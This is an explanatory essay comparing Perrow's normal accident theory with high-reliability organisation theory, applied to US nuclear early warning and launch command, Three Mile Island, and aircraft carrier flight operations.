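# Normal accident theory versus high-reliability theory applied to nuclear warning and command

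## What do nuclear warning and command systems have to do?

Normal accident theory and high-reliability theory are rival accounts of safety in organisations that run hazardous technology. According to the first, serious accidents are inevitable in some kinds of system, while according to the second, good design and management can almost entirely prevent them. The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both against the history of American nuclear forces in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), and scholars have argued over the result ever since. Nuclear forces are a hard case for either theory because the people who run them must be able to fire within minutes, at any hour, for decades, and must never fire by mistake.

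Nuclear command and control means the people, procedures, sensors and communications that leaders use to learn of an attack and to order or withhold the use of nuclear weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an estimate that the American version has 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) describes it as a patchwork added to over decades without an overall design. Most of what outsiders know about such systems concerns the United States, because other nuclear states have released much less.

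### From the sensor to the launch order

A ballistic missile's burning engines give off intense heat, which infrared satellites detect soon after launch. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) describes how ground stations pass the data at once to three command centres: NORAD, the joint US-Canadian warning command in Colorado; Strategic Command in Omaha, which runs the nuclear forces; and the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon. During the Cold War, Strategic Air Command (SAC) ran the bombers and land-based missiles, and its headquarters held Strategic Command's place in this chain.

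Radar provides a second check on satellite warnings. Five American stations, in Greenland, Britain, Alaska, California and Massachusetts, can detect an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM, the long-range land-based kind) in mid-flight, about ten minutes after launch. Satellites detect the heat of a burning rocket motor, while radar detects the echo from a solid object. Solar glare may resemble a rocket plume to an infrared satellite, but it produces no matching radar track. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report to the Armed Services Committee, Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) called this cross-check a fundamental feature of the design.

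The satellites also increased the warning time. According to the National Security Archive's *False Warnings of Soviet Missile Attacks during 1979-80 Led to Alert Actions* (2012), the early-warning radars of the early 1960s gave about 15 minutes' notice of a missile attack, and the satellites that followed gave 25 to 30 minutes. The 1960s radars gave only three to seven minutes' notice of missiles launched from submarines off the American coast.

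Someone then has to work out what the data mean. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 “Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations”* (Hayes, 2026) examines a 2011 Strategic Command document that divides this work into detection (picking out a launch from background such as aurora), discrimination (deciding whether the launch is a threat) and notification (passing the result to the command centres). The document acknowledges that operators can adjust the rate of spurious reports but cannot reduce it to zero. A sensor sensitive enough to detect every launch will also report things that are not launches.

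Ambiguous data bring the duty officers together in a conference. In 1980 there were three levels. A missile display conference joined the duty officers at the command posts. If the NORAD commander thought a threat possible, a threat assessment conference drew in more senior people, such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and the forces took first steps to protect themselves. A missile attack conference added the President. Hart and Goldwater gave the number of each:

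| Conference | 1979 | January to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display, possible threat to North America | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack | 0 | 0 |

Officers were therefore assessing a possible threat to North America about twice a week, and four cases in eighteen months went past the first level. No missile attack conference had ever been held when the senators reported in October 1980. Much of the work was routine. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defensive Watch* describes NORAD following the same procedure when foreign countries launched missiles. Advance notice makes it easier to tell a test from an attack. The United States and Russia have an arrangement for giving such notice, but China reportedly gave Washington little warning of a submarine missile test in July 2026, according to the Congressional Research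 Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

Only the President can order the use of American nuclear weapons, and the Congressional Research Service stresses that no one else has to agree. In an emergency conference, military leaders would describe the apparent attack and set out the options, most of them prepared beforehand. The President would choose one, prove his identity with a code from a card, and give the order. In Knight-Boyle's account, the Pentagon command centre can then send the order, a coded message of about 150 characters, within a minute. Launch crews compare its codes with codes from their own safes. ICBMs can leave as little as two minutes after the order arrives, and submarine missiles after about fifteen. Nobody can recall or disarm either kind in flight.

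An ICBM from Russia takes about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and a missile from a submarine closer to the coast might take half that. Blair (2007), a former missile launch officer and leading critic of quick-launch plans, puts the range at 12 to 30 minutes. Lewis, an arms-control scholar, estimates that launching a response takes two minutes for ICBMs and twelve for submarine missiles, which leaves at most 28 and 18 minutes, respectively, for everything else. Warning and assessment use up much of that. The Congressional Research Service reports estimates of less than ten minutes for the President's decision, while Lewis allows two or three minutes at best in a later timeline. The estimates differ mainly in how long officers need to become convinced that the attack is real. All assume the President wants to fire before the first warheads land, and an attack from submarines would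 leave even less time.

### Alert levels and launch on warning

What a force can do in those minutes depends on its readiness. The US military grades readiness on a five-step scale of defence conditions, from DEFCON 5 in ordinary peacetime to DEFCON 1 when nuclear war is imminent. Individual forces also have their own alert routines. In 1980 SAC kept bomber crews on call near their aircraft. If missiles were reported, a duty officer could send the crews out to start their engines, so that the bombers might escape before the missiles arrived. Hart and Goldwater defended this as prudent because senior people would still have to make many more decisions before an attack.

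Bombers can wait on the runway, or take off and turn back, but ICBMs have no such intermediate stage, and the ICBM force stays on high alert all the time. The end of the Cold War did not change the alert status of the Minuteman ICBMs (National Security Archive, 2019).

Missile silos do not move, so an enemy knows where to aim. This vulnerability is the reason for launch on warning, the option of firing the missiles when sensors indicate an attack, before the enemy warheads arrive. Officials often call much the same option "launch under attack." A president could instead wait for certainty and retaliate with submarines at sea, which would probably survive a first strike.

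Defenders and critics disagree about whether presidents should have the option at all. According to the Congressional Research Service's summary, defenders say that a choice between prompt and delayed retaliation strengthens deterrence, and that a president and his advisers would be unlikely to mistake ambiguous data for an all-out attack. Critics say the deadline itself creates pressure to fire. Blair calls much of the decision process "quasi-automatic" and compares it to "going to war by checklist". The main disagreement is over how a person would behave with a few minutes left and a high-confidence report of incoming missiles. No American president is known to have been in that position, so neither side can cite a case.

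### Always and never

The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety* states that each weapon must always detonate on its target when the President authorises it, and never otherwise. Cortino and Murphy apply the same rule to the whole command system. A presidential order must always reach crews who can carry it out, and no weapon may leave or explode without one. The political scientist Peter Feaver called this always/never requirement a dilemma, and Sagan took up the phrase in a passage reproduced in Milan's *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*. Sagan wrote that "always" had meant being ready to hit an enormous variety of Soviet targets at a moment's notice, on any day of the year, even after a nuclear attack on the United States. He thought political leaders had asked the military to do the impossible.

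The need to be sure of firing quickly conflicts with the need to prevent mistakes, because most safeguards against mistakes take time or require agreement. For example, five two-officer crews control a squadron of 50 ICBMs, and the votes of two crews are enough to launch. Knight-Boyle points out that the missiles would still launch if six of the ten officers refused. This rule helps a valid order succeed even if some crews are dead or unwilling, but it also means that three crews who suspect an order rests on an error cannot stop the other two from launching.

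Hayes found a similar trade-off in the system that warns American forces overseas of shorter-range missiles. Commanders knowingly accept more false reports in return for speed. In peacetime, an operator must take two separate actions to release a warning message, to guard against slips. In a crisis, the site commander may reduce that to one, which removes the check when a false report would be most dangerous.

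The stakes are far higher with launch on warning. Knight-Boyle warns that a president under severe time pressure might decide before the ground radars have added anything to the satellite report. If planners cut a minute from the time it takes to launch missiles, and the President uses it to fire sooner, there is one minute less for somebody to notice that the second sensor shows nothing while the launch can still be stopped. The President could instead use that minute to deliberate, but faster equipment does make the decision hastier when the plan is to launch before the incoming warheads arrive. *A Limit to Safety*, Borrie's paper for the UN's disarmament research institute, quotes Blair's finding that steps to speed deliberate use competed with steps to prevent aberrant use in both the American and the Soviet systems, especially in crises.

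### Four different events

People who write about nuclear accidents often run together four things that have different causes and call for different safeguards.

- A false alarm is a report of an attack that is not happening. The source may be a natural phenomenon, a broken part or a human slip, and the report by itself hurts nobody.
- A weapon accident is a crash, fire, fall or similar mishap involving a nuclear weapon. The worst outcome is a nuclear explosion that nobody ordered, and protection depends heavily on how engineers build the warhead.
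- An unauthorised launch is the firing of a weapon by someone without a valid order. Coded locks and the rule that two people must turn keys together exist to prevent it.
- A war begun by mistake starts with a real order from a real leader who has misunderstood the situation, for instance by believing a false alarm or misreading an opponent's exercise.

A Department of Defense manual makes some of the same distinctions, listing weapon accidents and unauthorised acts as separate dangers. Chatham House, the London policy institute, also distinguishes accidental use from inadvertent escalation, in which a conflict grows into a nuclear war that nobody set out to start.

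The distinction matters most for a mistaken war, because locks and codes do nothing to prevent it. If a president orders a strike because of a false alarm, every device after the sensor can still work as designed. The identity code is genuine, the crews authenticate the order, the keys turn and the warheads work. Knight-Boyle rates the chance of a launch without a presidential order as extremely low, but holds that protection against miscalculation depends on people and their judgement. One kind of event can also set off another. For example, an accidental explosion at a military base during a crisis might be mistaken for the start of an attack.

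A nuclear near-miss is an incident that did no ultimate harm but could plausibly have led to a nuclear detonation, launch or war had something else gone differently. How many there have been depends on what counts as plausible and on what governments have disclosed. Borrie reproduces a Chatham House list of 13 cases between 1962 and 2002, including false alarms, military exercises and regional crises. Incidents involving the weapons themselves are far more numerous. Drawing on the journalist Eric Schlosser, Borrie puts the American total in the thousands, including plane crashes, fires and missile explosions. Chatham House cautions that the full extent of past incidents is unclear.

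Despite all this, no accident has caused a nuclear explosion, nobody is known to have launched a nuclear weapon without authority, and no false alarm or misunderstanding has started a nuclear war. The cross-checks, locks and trained officers may have worked as intended. Some of the incidents may also have come close to disaster and stopped short only by chance, for example because no second fault or political crisis occurred on the same day. Sagan judged that the American military had managed its task "with less success than we knew" but with more than anyone should reasonably have expected. That leaves the question of how much of the success came from good organisation and how much from luck.

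## Why does normal accident theory expect such systems to fail?

Normal accident theory grew out of the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where a reactor at a nuclear power station partly melted down. A US government commission asked Charles Perrow, a sociologist who studied organisations, to help investigate. He had never thought about industrial accidents before, according to IEEE Spectrum's *A Career That's No Accident*. He published a first version of his theory in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981) and the full one in *Normal Accidents* (1984, enlarged in 1999). He concluded that some systems will have serious accidents because of how their parts fit together. Better training, equipment and management can make these accidents rarer but cannot rule them out. If he is right, a long safe record in such a system is partly due to luck.

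### From small failures to an accident

Perrow starts from the fact that nothing people build is perfect. Design, equipment, procedures, operators, supplies and the environment can all go wrong. Builders know this, so they add backups, buffers and alarms, which usually cope well with one failure at a time.

The accidents the theory describes begin when two or more failures interact in a way nobody planned for. Engineers can work out what would happen if each part of a plant broke, but they can't do this for every combination of parts, as SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute, notes in its summary of the theory. Staff at Three Mile Island estimated that the plant had one or two thousand valves. A thousand valves make 499,500 pairs and more than 166 million sets of three. Nearly all of these combinations are harmless, but nobody can check them all to find the dangerous ones.

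Operators then have to work out what is wrong from instruments that engineers designed for expected faults. Perrow wrote that the interactions are often incomprehensible "for some critical period of time". People settle on a familiar explanation and discount readings that do not fit it. The right response to the familiar fault may then make the real one worse. If the process is also fast and hard to stop, the damage spreads before anyone understands what is wrong.

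Perrow called the result a system accident, or normal accident. In a component failure accident, by contrast, the failures follow a sequence people could have anticipated, as when a crane's cable snaps and the load falls on the boiler below. Component failure accidents are far more common, and Perrow thought people could prevent them. He considered only system accidents inevitable.

### Three Mile Island

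At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, pumps in the non-nuclear part of the Three Mile Island plant stopped sending water to the steam generators, which draw heat from the reactor. The reactor shut itself down, as it should have. The *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, published by the American nuclear regulator, the NRC, reports that pressure then rose in the reactor's cooling system and a relief valve opened to reduce it. The valve stuck open, and cooling water poured out through it as steam.

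A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. Meanwhile, backup pumps were pushing water against two valves that workers had left shut after maintenance. According to Piccard's *Book Review*, a detailed summary of Perrow's book, a repair tag hid one of the lights that might have revealed the shut valves, and eight minutes passed before anyone noticed them.

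No instrument measured the water level over the reactor core, so the operators judged it from the level in the pressurizer, a tank connected to the cooling system. That level was rising even though the core was losing water. They had been trained not to let the pressurizer fill, because that could damage the plant, so they cut back the emergency cooling water. The core overheated and more than half of it melted. TMIA's *The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island*, from a local watchdog group, reports that the valve stayed open for two hours and 22 minutes. The small release of radiation had no detectable effect on anyone's health.

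Perrow counted four failures: the pumps, the closed valves, the stuck relief valve and the misleading light. He wrote in *Accidents, Normal* (Perrow, 2001) that three of the four had happened before and that operators could easily have handled any of them alone. Together they produced a situation that made no sense to the people in the control room. So many alarms sounded that the operators had to turn some off, and at one point the computer printout was an hour and a half behind. One supervisor later testified that "each time we made a decision it was based on something we knew about".

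The President's commission put most of the blame on the operators. Perrow objected that cutting back the water was an error only in hindsight, and that some of the manufacturer's own experts had shared the operators' fear of filling the pressurizer. After the accident the manufacturer told plants to keep the water on. Some months later that instruction proved dangerous at another plant, and the experts moved back towards their earlier advice.

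### Complexity and coupling

The theory depends on two properties. Interactive complexity means that parts of a system can affect one another in unplanned ways that operators cannot readily understand. Tight coupling means that one step follows another quickly and in a fixed order, with little slack to stop or recover. Perrow listed the characteristics of each property, which the following table puts in plainer words.

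| Marks of interactive complexity | Marks of tight coupling |
|---|---|
| Unrelated parts sit close together | The process cannot wait |
| Several parts depend on one shared part | The steps have a fixed order |
| Subsystems connect with one another | Only one method reaches the goal |
| There are many feedback loops | Supplies, equipment and staff have little slack |
| Controls affect one another | Backups and buffers exist only where designers put them |
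| Operators rely on indirect readings | Substitutes are few and planned in advance |
| People only partly understand the process | |

One of Perrow's cases shows how physical closeness can link parts of a system that nobody designed to be connected, here a ship's cargo and its engines. The tanker *Dauntless Colocotronis* scraped a sunken wreck in the Mississippi, and the gash happened to be where an oil tank adjoined the pump room. Oil seeped into the pump room, where the heat thinned it, and then past a shaft seal into the engine room, where it evaporated and exploded.

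Complexity in this sense has little to do with size or sophistication. Perrow regarded fighter aircraft production as linear, meaning that its steps affect one another in expected or visible ways. Even in a complex system, most interactions are linear. Piccard puts the linear share at perhaps 90 per cent in systems prone to these accidents, compared with 99 per cent in others.

Perrow crossed the two properties to make a chart with four quadrants. The version below gives some of his examples and the kind of authority he thought each quadrant needs.

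| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dams, railways: central control | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft, nuclear weapons, military early warning: central and local control at once |
| **Loose coupling** | Assembly lines, the post office: either will do | Universities, research firms: local control |

Perrow expected system accidents where operators do not understand what is happening and have no time to work it out. A failing dam leaves little time to respond, but the failure is easy to understand. Universities are full of surprises, but there is usually time to find a substitute for an absent teacher or reverse a bad decision.

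### Where nuclear weapons and early warning sit

Perrow thought of early warning as tightly coupled, which makes sense because warning times are short, the steps follow a fixed sequence and nobody can recall the missiles. The computer scientist Borning (1987) pointed out that short warning times also force the military to rely on computers to analyse the data, which leaves people less opportunity to examine it themselves.

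A false alarm in June 1980 illustrates the complexity. A chip costing 46 cents failed in a device that routed messages from NORAD to the command posts. The device constantly sent test messages to show that the line was working. These had the same format as a real attack warning, but with a zero for the number of missiles. The fault changed some of the zeros to twos. NORAD's staff knew what they had told the device to send but had no display of what it was actually sending. Perrow compared this to the valve light at Three Mile Island. The failure of one shared part had caused false warnings at several command posts, and the staff in charge of it had only indirect information about what it was doing.

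But Perrow also saw a strength in the warning system. False alarms were so common, he wrote, that the people handling them had probably worked out their responses quite well. When the same fault recurred three days later, they identified the alarm as false in under three minutes. Reactor operators facing their first meltdown have not had this kind of practice.

Coupling also depends on how a government plans to respond to a warning. It is tighter under launch on warning than under a plan to wait and retaliate from submarines, even with the same satellites and computers. Coupling can change from day to day. SINTEF reports the organisational theorist Karl Weick's argument that systems become more complex and more tightly coupled under strain. His example was the 1977 collision of two jumbo jets at Tenerife, when the airport was overcrowded and visibility was poor. A nuclear crisis could have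 a similar effect on warning and command, as forces go on alert and commanders shorten their checks.

### The dilemma of authority

Perrow thought no organisation could manage both complexity and tight coupling well. In a complex system, the people closest to the equipment need freedom to depart from the rules, because only they can make sense of an unexpected fault. In a tightly coupled system, there is no time for local experiments and only the people at the top can see the whole, so their subordinates need to carry out rehearsed responses quickly and exactly. If a system has both properties, its staff must use their own judgement and also follow orders without question. Perrow called this "difficult, and perhaps impossible". He found that designers and managers usually settled on central control.

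Nuclear command has the same difficulty. The authority to launch is at the top, but the person most likely to recognise a faulty sensor is a duty officer or technician far below. An officer free to dismiss a false warning could also dismiss a real one.

Some organisations avoid the dilemma by giving local staff authority to act in one direction only. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, note that the lowest-ranking sailor on an aircraft carrier can abort a landing. This works because aborting is almost always safe. Nuclear forces have no such simple rule, because under the always/never requirement stopping a valid order is also a failure. A government that can safely wait comes closer to having such a rule, since a mistaken delay would do it less harm than a mistaken launch.

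Perrow advised making dangerous systems simpler and more loosely coupled where possible. He did not think adding safety devices was enough, because they create new interactions. If a system could kill very large numbers of people and nobody could redesign it, he thought society should weigh the danger against the consequences of doing without it. He recommended abandoning nuclear power and nuclear weapons, but tolerating and improving chemical plants.

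### How well does the theory hold up?

Leveson and colleagues, who come mainly from engineering, accept that complexity and coupling make a system harder to run safely, but object that Perrow's terms are too vague to classify systems. Engineers distinguish several kinds of complexity and of coupling, and call for different protections against each. They also regard coupling as a cause of complexity, which would mean the chart's two axes are not independent.

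Their next complaint is that Perrow classified whole industries when he should have classified designs. Nuclear plants can differ in how tightly coupled they are, even though they all use nuclear reactions. This seems right, and Perrow's own work supports it. He reported that Canadian reactors were more forgiving than American ones, and that air traffic control had become less tightly coupled as new rules kept aircraft further apart. The same reasoning applies to nuclear forces, where treating "early warning" as a single category hides the difference between a plan to launch immediately and a plan to wait.

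Leveson and colleagues also accuse Perrow of confusing likelihood with hazard. Risk combines the chance of an event with its severity, and the chart covers only the chance. A bakery and a refinery both transform materials, for example, but a bakery cannot release a toxic cloud. The objection is a fair criticism of the chart but less fair of the book, in which Perrow said that complex systems need not be dangerous and ranked systems by their potential for catastrophe in a separate chart.

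Finally, they argue that accident rates do not match the theory. Commercial aircraft are in the dangerous quadrant but rarely crash, and no nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident. Mining and manufacturing are outside it but have many accidents. The evidence from mining and manufacturing is weaker than it looks. Their examples of dangerous manufacturing are oil refineries and chemical plants, but Perrow himself put chemical plants in the dangerous quadrant. He also judged that the mining accidents he described were not system accidents, so a high death rate in mines does not count against his theory, which is about system accidents.

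The safe record of nuclear weapons is a more serious challenge to the theory. Perrow answered that "normal" describes a property of the system, not how often accidents happen: "It is normal for us to die, but we only do it once." An accident also becomes a catastrophe only under certain conditions, such as an unfavorable wind or a crowd of people nearby. After a gas leak killed thousands of people at Bhopal in India in 1984, the US government counted 17 releases in 20 years at American plants that could have been as deadly, but each time some such condition was missing.

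Normal accident theory calls accidents in such systems inevitable, but it provides no way to estimate how likely one is in a given year. Without that estimate, the claim is not very informative, because any risk above zero becomes a near certainty if it continues for long enough. If a system has the same independent chance *p* of a catastrophe every year, its chance of surviving 80 years without one is (1 − *p*)^80. That is 45 per cent if *p* is 1 per cent, and 92 per cent if *p* is 0.1 per cent. Eighty safe years are therefore compatible with a risk that most people would find intolerable and also with one ten times smaller.

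When Perrow did predict how often accidents would happen, he included "near accidents", a category too vague for the prediction to be checked. In 1981 he counted at least sixteen serious accidents or near accidents in the short history of American nuclear power, and expected about sixteen more within five years. The NRC still ranks Three Mile Island as the worst accident at an American commercial reactor, and credits the reforms that followed with reducing the risk.

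Perrow's chart may also rest on circular reasoning. He admitted that he might have judged some systems complex and tightly coupled because he already knew that they had system accidents. The accidents would then be evidence for the same classification that is supposed to explain them. He wrote that "there is no way to avoid this possible circularity" and that someone would have to test the scheme on other systems with stricter measures. He later cited work by Wolf and Berniker, who measured complexity and coupling in the petroleum industry and found support for the theory. Their work partly answers the objection for refineries, but not for nuclear command.

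Silvast and Kelman (2013), in *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?*, doubt that any evidence could refute the theory. However long a system runs without an accident, one may still happen, and an analyst can often draw the system's boundaries so that an accident does or does not count as a system accident. They still recommend teaching the theory to people who design and run hazardous technology. Applying the theory loosely makes it even harder to test. MIT Technology Review's *Normal Accidents* (2000) claimed that Bhopal, the Chernobyl reactor explosion and the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* confirmed Perrow's theory perfectly, but Perrow said that none of them was truly a system accident, because people had made large, avoidable mistakes in each case.

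*Was Three Mile Island a 'Normal Accident'?* (Hopkins 2001) disputes Perrow's explanation of the theory's founding case, and some of the evidence supporting that challenge is in Perrow's own 1981 article. In September 1977, the type of valve that later stuck open at Three Mile Island also stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there also cut back the emergency water. The reactor was running at only about nine per cent of its capacity and escaped damage. An engineer from the manufacturer investigated and urged the company to warn other plants, but colleagues misunderstood his memo, passed it around and left it unanswered. The warning went out only after the Three Mile Island accident.

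Perrow replied that such warnings stand out only in hindsight. The regulator was receiving about 2,000 reports of safety-related events a year, and no operator could remember them all or know in an emergency which one applied. This explains well why the people in the control room were baffled that morning, but it is less convincing as proof that the accident was inevitable, because at least one engineer had seen the danger and knew what instruction to send. A company that took his memo seriously might have prevented the meltdown without making the reactor any simpler.

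## How does high-reliability theory explain organisations that rarely fail?

Some organisations do act on warnings like that engineer's memo, and high-reliability theory grew out of a study of them. In the mid-1980s a group at the University of California, Berkeley, noticed that a few organisations running dangerous technology had far fewer accidents than they expected from Perrow's theory. The political scientists Todd La Porte and Gene Rochlin and the organisational psychologist Karlene Roberts founded the group. Accident research usually works backwards from a disaster, but the Berkeley group watched people at work on ordinary days and asked why so little went wrong.

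### The Berkeley project

*The Legacy of the High Reliability Organization Project* (Bourrier, 2011) lists the three organisations the group studied first: the American air traffic control system; the power generation and electric operations departments of Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), a Californian utility; and peacetime flight operations on two aircraft carriers, USS *Enterprise* and USS *Carl Vinson*. The group later added PG&E's nuclear power station at Diablo Canyon. It never studied nuclear command. The carriers were nuclear-powered, but the researchers went aboard to study how crews launch and land aircraft.

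The project opened with a one-day workshop on the *Carl Vinson*, where managers from all three organisations found they faced much the same challenges. In *Advancing Organizational Reliability*, a later history of the field, Roberts recalls that questionnaires and formal interviews were of little value because the researchers did not yet know enough to ask the right questions. So they went to sea with the two ships, under four different captains, through training off California and across the Pacific into the South China Sea.

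The carriers became the best-known case because they looked the least likely to succeed. One senior officer told the researchers to imagine San Francisco airport cut down to a single short runway that rocks from side to side, with aircraft taking off and landing at the same time, crews refuelling them with the engines running, and live bombs lying around the deck. The officer added that half of the 20-year-olds doing the work had never seen an aeroplane up close. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) reports that almost the whole crew changed about every 40 months and that half of the officers left each year. Nobody on or off the ship knew every task needed to fly the aircraft safely, and much of what the crew knew was not in any manual.

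### What happens on the deck

Even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck could stop flight operations without asking anyone, and had a duty to do so if they saw danger. Officers might review the decision afterwards, but they did not punish a sailor for being wrong, and they often publicly congratulated one who was right. During flying, the crew worked more like a group of colleagues than the hierarchy of salutes and formal orders the researchers had expected, because events moved too fast to send questions up the chain of command.

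Landings show how the checks overlapped. A landing aircraft catches a steel cable with a hook on its tail, and a machine below deck, called an arresting-gear engine, brakes the cable. The crew has to set each of four engines for the weight of the incoming aircraft. Setting one for too heavy an aircraft can tear the hook out, while setting it too light may let the plane roll off the end of the deck into the sea.

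Separate teams in separate compartments set the four engines by hand. Two other places on the ship repeated the settings, and as many as a dozen people might be listening on the same circuit. The talk sounded like chatter to an outsider. Experienced sailors barely followed the words, but they reacted almost at once to anything that broke the usual pattern. Keeping the teams apart also guarded against common-mode failure, in which one cause disables several supposedly independent parts. All the engines could be set wrong together only if the mistake came from the control tower, which had further checks of its own.

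This depended on constant training. Nearly everyone aboard was learning one job while teaching another, and Rochlin and colleagues called the ship "one gigantic school". Long-serving petty officers carried knowledge from ship to ship and defended proven methods, while young officers arrived with new ideas and questioned those methods. The researchers came to think that the high turnover, which ought to have been a weakness, helped keep the crew alert. They regarded a stable, unchallenging routine as one of the great threats to reliability, because it leads people to stop paying attention.

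The crews also rewarded people for reporting their own mistakes. The Field Guide's *Organizing for High Reliability*, a summary of later work by Karl Weick, Kathleen Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld, mentions a sailor who reported losing a tool. The report grounded every aircraft, because a loose tool can wreck a jet engine, but the sailor received a commendation for making it. Punishing the sailor would have given the rest of the crew good reason to keep quiet about the next lost tool.

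### A way out of the dilemma of authority

Perrow doubted that any organisation could combine central and local control. The Berkeley group answered that an aircraft carrier switches between them. In routine work, decisions followed rank. When the tempo rose, they moved to whoever knew most about the problem, regardless of rank. La Porte and Paula Consolini described this pattern in *Working in Practice But Not in Theory* (1991). Senior officers kept watch and stepped in only when they saw something about to go wrong. One officer suggested thinking of these arrangements as overlays that the crew added to the formal organisation as circumstances required.

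Training makes the switch possible. Leaders have already shaped their subordinates' decisions by drilling them in shared procedures and priorities, so they can let them act alone when there is no time to consult. Rank still mattered, and Rochlin and colleagues thought that a settled hierarchy made informal cooperation easier because officers had less reason to compete by hoarding information.

Leveson and colleagues doubt that this works everywhere. Operators who ignored a procedure have sometimes prevented an accident and have often caused one, and usually no one can tell which it will be until afterwards. Their example is a pilot who breaks off a landing at a busy airport. This is the right decision if the runway is blocked, but some pilots who did it came too close to an aircraft taking off from a crossing runway. Those pilots could not see all the traffic, whereas there is usually almost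 no other air traffic around an aircraft carrier.

The carriers show that Perrow was too pessimistic in calling the combination perhaps impossible. But their example does not establish that it is possible when the people who must act lack information that only the centre has, as a missile crew does when ordered to launch.

### Five hallmarks and an older definition

Most people now know the theory through a paper that Weick, Sutcliffe and Obstfeld published in 1999. They shifted attention from how reliable organisations are arranged to how their members think, and described five habits that together produce what they called collective mindfulness:

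- Preoccupation with failure. Staff treat any lapse or near-miss as evidence about the health of the whole system, and they distrust long success because it breeds complacency. Traficom's *Organizing for Reliable Work*, from the Finnish transport agency, describes people who assume "that each day will be a bad day".
- Reluctance to simplify. They keep several explanations in play and double-check the obvious one.
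- Sensitivity to operations. They maintain a shared, up-to-date picture of what is happening.
- Commitment to resilience. They prepare to contain surprises that nobody managed to prevent, often by forming a temporary group around the problem.
- Deference to expertise. Decisions move to the person who knows most. The 1999 paper called this "underspecification of structures", and the plainer name came later.

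Some of these habits address the weaknesses Perrow described. A reluctance to simplify, for example, should guard against the kind of misreading that happened at Three Mile Island. Weick and colleagues also argued that mindful staff can make a complex system easier to understand and loosen its coupling. The first claim is plausible, but the second has limits because some deadlines are physical. Alert officers may interpret a warning sooner, though they cannot extend a missile's flight time.

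The Berkeley group originally defined a high-reliability organisation by the demands on it. Roberts reproduces six criteria that Rochlin set out in 1993. The organisation must have very few failures for society to let it continue, and it must also deliver a high level of service. It cannot easily trade safety against output. It cannot learn its main task by trial and error, because the first error might leave no chance to try again. It must manage a complex technology in real time, and outsiders notice and criticise any decline almost at once.

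Bourrier stresses the first of these. In her account, an organisation counts as high-reliability only if society insists that it must not fail, and many dangerous activities do not meet that test. The group never included NASA, for example. She calls the looser modern usage, which covers any organisation that puts people or the environment at risk, "a corruption of the original meaning".

The five hallmarks encouraged looser use of the term because anybody can try to adopt them. In *Managing the Unexpected*, Weick and Sutcliffe recommend mindful working to company managers worried about poor earnings and failed products. Hospitals took up the idea after a 1999 report on deaths from medical error. The Berkeley researchers had deliberately avoided giving recommendations. Rochlin came to regret the name "high-reliability" because it suggested that an organisation had met a fixed standard, and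 he thought "reliability-seeking" might have been better.

If researchers give the label only to organisations with excellent records, it is true by definition that high-reliability organisations rarely fail. To explain those records, the theory needs evidence that the organisations' habits cause them.

### How good is the evidence?

The group chose its cases because they were already successful. Bourrier says this was deliberate and that the researchers never meant to take a large sample and sort the reliable organisations from the rest. This was sensible for a first study, which had to look at successful organisations to learn how they work, but it cannot show that their practices caused their success. Other organisations may have trained just as hard, listened to junior staff and had accidents anyway, and a study of successes alone would miss them. Leveson and colleagues make this objection,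 and Roberts concedes that most researchers in the field still choose their cases this way.

The sample was also very small, and the group studied parts of organisations, such as flight operations on a carrier, rather than whole ones. The navigation bridge of *Enterprise* worked under stricter and more traditional rules than its flight operations, and the ship ran aground on a rock off San Diego around the time of the research. Rochlin and colleagues thought an unusually demanding exercise might have contributed. In 2010, a PG&E gas pipeline exploded in San Bruno, California. The group had studied the company's electricity business, so the explosion does not refute its findings, but it does show that good practice in one department may not spread to others.

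A few comparisons within the carrier study are more persuasive. The Navy cut two weeks from one ship's preparation to save money, so the crew had to finish training during a difficult exercise at sea. The researchers saw higher risks to people and equipment. The first crew of a new carrier, fresh from the shipyard, could not even arrange aircraft on the deck efficiently. In both cases, crews with less practice performed worse in the same kind of organisation, as the theory predicts. But these were observers' impressions from a handful of voyages.

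Perrow suspected the observers of having "gone native", or grown too close to the people they were studying. They did have reason to be grateful to the Navy. In their 1987 article, published in a Navy journal, they thanked it for hosting them and warned against cutting the time that ships spend at sea. However, Perrow and Sagan worked mostly from documents written after things went wrong, and accident reports don't show what a crew does on the days when it catches its mistakes.

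By April 1987, when *Enterprise* made her 250,000th arrested landing, her crew had made about a million engine settings, with no recorded case of a wrong setting causing the loss of an aircraft. In the carrier study, experienced sailors estimated that six or seven serious setting errors had occurred across the entire fleet in twenty years, from which the researchers estimated a rate of about one per million settings. At that rate, a carrier would average one serious error in a million settings, with a probability of e^−1, or about 37 per cent, of having none by luck. An average carrier would therefore often have a record as clean as that of *Enterprise*.

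The fleet's record is impressive, but it is based partly on memory. According to the theory, the overlapping checks save aircraft, but nobody can say how often they did, because the Navy kept no record of wrong settings that somebody corrected in time.

Serious accidents still happen. USNI News (2016) reported that an arresting-gear failure injured eight sailors and damaged two parked aircraft, while the landing plane dropped off the front of the deck and barely climbed away. The Navy traced the failure to mistakes by the maintenance crew. One accident in a large fleet is compatible with a very low accident rate, so it is weak evidence against the theory.

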